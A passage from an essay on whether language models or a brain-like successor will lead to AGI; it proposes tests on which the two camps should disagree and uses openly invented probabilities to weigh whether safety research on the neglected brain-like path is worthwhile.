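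Early versions might also be useless even if the idea behind them is sound. A reader of Astral Codex Ten points out that a system able to learn on the job, but 100 times more slowly than a person, would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person learns in 5 to 10. No employer would accept that, so a laboratory could be close to something important without having a product it could sell.

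### Tests on which the two sides should disagree

A test is useful if the two sides expect different results. The table lists seven such tests. Byrnes's expectations follow from his published arguments, though he has not endorsed these versions of the tests. His opponents here are people who think that language models will be enough, either alone or with modest additions.

| Test | Result Byrnes should expect | Result his opponents should expect |
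|---|---|---|
| Teach a model a subject missing from its training data, such as linear algebra, using only text in its context window | It fails on problems the textbooks don't cover, however many notes it writes | With enough notes and reasoning, it does nearly as well as a copy retrained on the textbooks |
| Let a group of models retrain themselves for a year on an unfamiliar subject, with no human data | New concepts dry up after a few rounds | Each round builds on the one before |
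| Give a model an unfamiliar robot to operate | Each new robot needs more data or engineering | The model improves within hours, as a person would |
| Count how often people have to step in while a model runs a small business | The number levels off well above zero | The number keeps falling towards zero |
| Give AI research agents ten times the budget | They run out of good ideas long before a human team would | Their results keep pace with the money |
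| Watch whether firms hand over whole jobs to AI | They still need people to assign and connect the work | They hand over more as the software and their habits improve |
| Move a brain-inspired program from objects or games to language without redesigning it | Some program eventually manages it on modest hardware | Each new subject needs new built-in structure or enormous computing power |

The self-retraining test is probably the most informative because it tests Byrnes's claim about closed systems of language models. Suppose he gives success a 5% chance and his opponents give it 60% (these numbers are also invented). If someone is 48% confident that the weakness is lasting, their confidence should fall to about 7% if the models succeed and rise to about 69% if they fail. Three years of general progress moved the same imaginary person by only 12 points.

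Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new concept and how to keep human knowledge out. A mathematical subject would be easiest to judge, though proof checkers would give the models an advantage.

The small business is a better everyday measure than Byrnes's own criterion of a company with $1 billion in revenue, because it gives a result every month. Before the business opens, both sides should agree not to count signatures and other legal formalities.

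The evidence from firms is the hardest to interpret. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the explanation that AI has spread slowly outside coding only because all new technology spreads slowly. He thinks the models lack the abilities that most jobs require, and cites Byrnes in support. He may be right, but regulation, old software and cautious managers would also slow the spread of a capable system. Slow adoption is likely whether or not the models have these abilities, so it should change few minds. Very fast adoption of AI for whole jobs would be stronger evidence against Byrnes's view.

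Robots allow a fairer comparison because nobody has to guess at managers' motives, and the test applies to both kinds of AI. If language-model systems learned to use new robots within hours, they would have one of the abilities that Byrnes expects only from the next paradigm. If a small brain-inspired system did so first, without a library of demonstrations, it would strengthen the case for a brain-like successor much more than Monty or AXIOM has.

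### When work on an unlikely path is still worth doing

Byrnes's choice of research could be a good one even if he loses the bet. Nearly everyone in AI safety is preparing for language models, so an additional researcher will probably contribute more by joining the few who are preparing for something else.

A simple model shows how far this argument goes. Imagine 100 safety researchers, of whom 95 prepare for language models and 5 for brain-like AGI. Assume that each doubling of the number on a path does the same amount of good if AGI comes by that path. The value of one more researcher is then proportional to the path's probability divided by the number of people already on it. If p is the probability of brain-like AGI, the two paths are equally good when

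p / 5 = (1 − p) / 95

which gives p = 5%. Above that, the next researcher should join the smaller group.

Nobody knows how a brain-like algorithm would work, so an hour of research on making it safe may achieve less than an hour of research on models that people can examine. If it achieves only a fifth as much, the break-even probability rises to about 21%.

The same test applies to the invented numbers from earlier. If the person who gave the paradigm bet 29% doubted language models because of one lasting weakness, the gains of the past three years would have lowered their confidence to about 24%. Work on brain-like AGI would still be slightly the better choice, even with the discount for difficulty. If they had instead expected language models to stall, their confidence would have fallen to about 4%, and the work would fail even the more generous test.

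The model leaves out timing, which Byrnes relies on heavily. Because he expects so little warning, he thinks researchers have to prepare while the approach still looks irrelevant. He also expects training such a system to take so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it, which would leave regulators few ways to control it. If Alexander is right that the new paradigm is a small step from current models, early work would be worth less, because there would be more warning and existing safety teams could apply much of what they know.

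Language models might also be able to do the research themselves later. Byrnes doubts it, because he expects them to remain ordinary tools. He doesn't expect brain-like systems to solve the problem either, since he thinks any that could help with alignment could more easily invent superintelligence. Someone more impressed by what language models did in 2026 could reasonably prefer to wait for their help, or to spend the time making sure it would be trustworthy.

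A critic once told Byrnes there was no guarantee that AI wouldn't stall for 30 years. Byrnes agreed but said a guarantee was the wrong threshold, since people buy fire insurance without being sure of a fire. He distinguishes this from Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome is supposed to outweigh everything else. At a probability of 20% or 30%, the insurance comparison is good. Somewhere below 5%, the argument starts to depend on the size of the catastrophe instead of its likelihood, and the same argument could be made for many other remote dangers.

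The argument also weakens as more researchers move to brain-like AGI. If 20 of the 100 researchers already worked on it, the break-even probability would be 20%, or about 56% with the discount for difficulty. Neglect can justify a few more people joining Byrnes, but moving a large part of the field would require more confidence in the bet.
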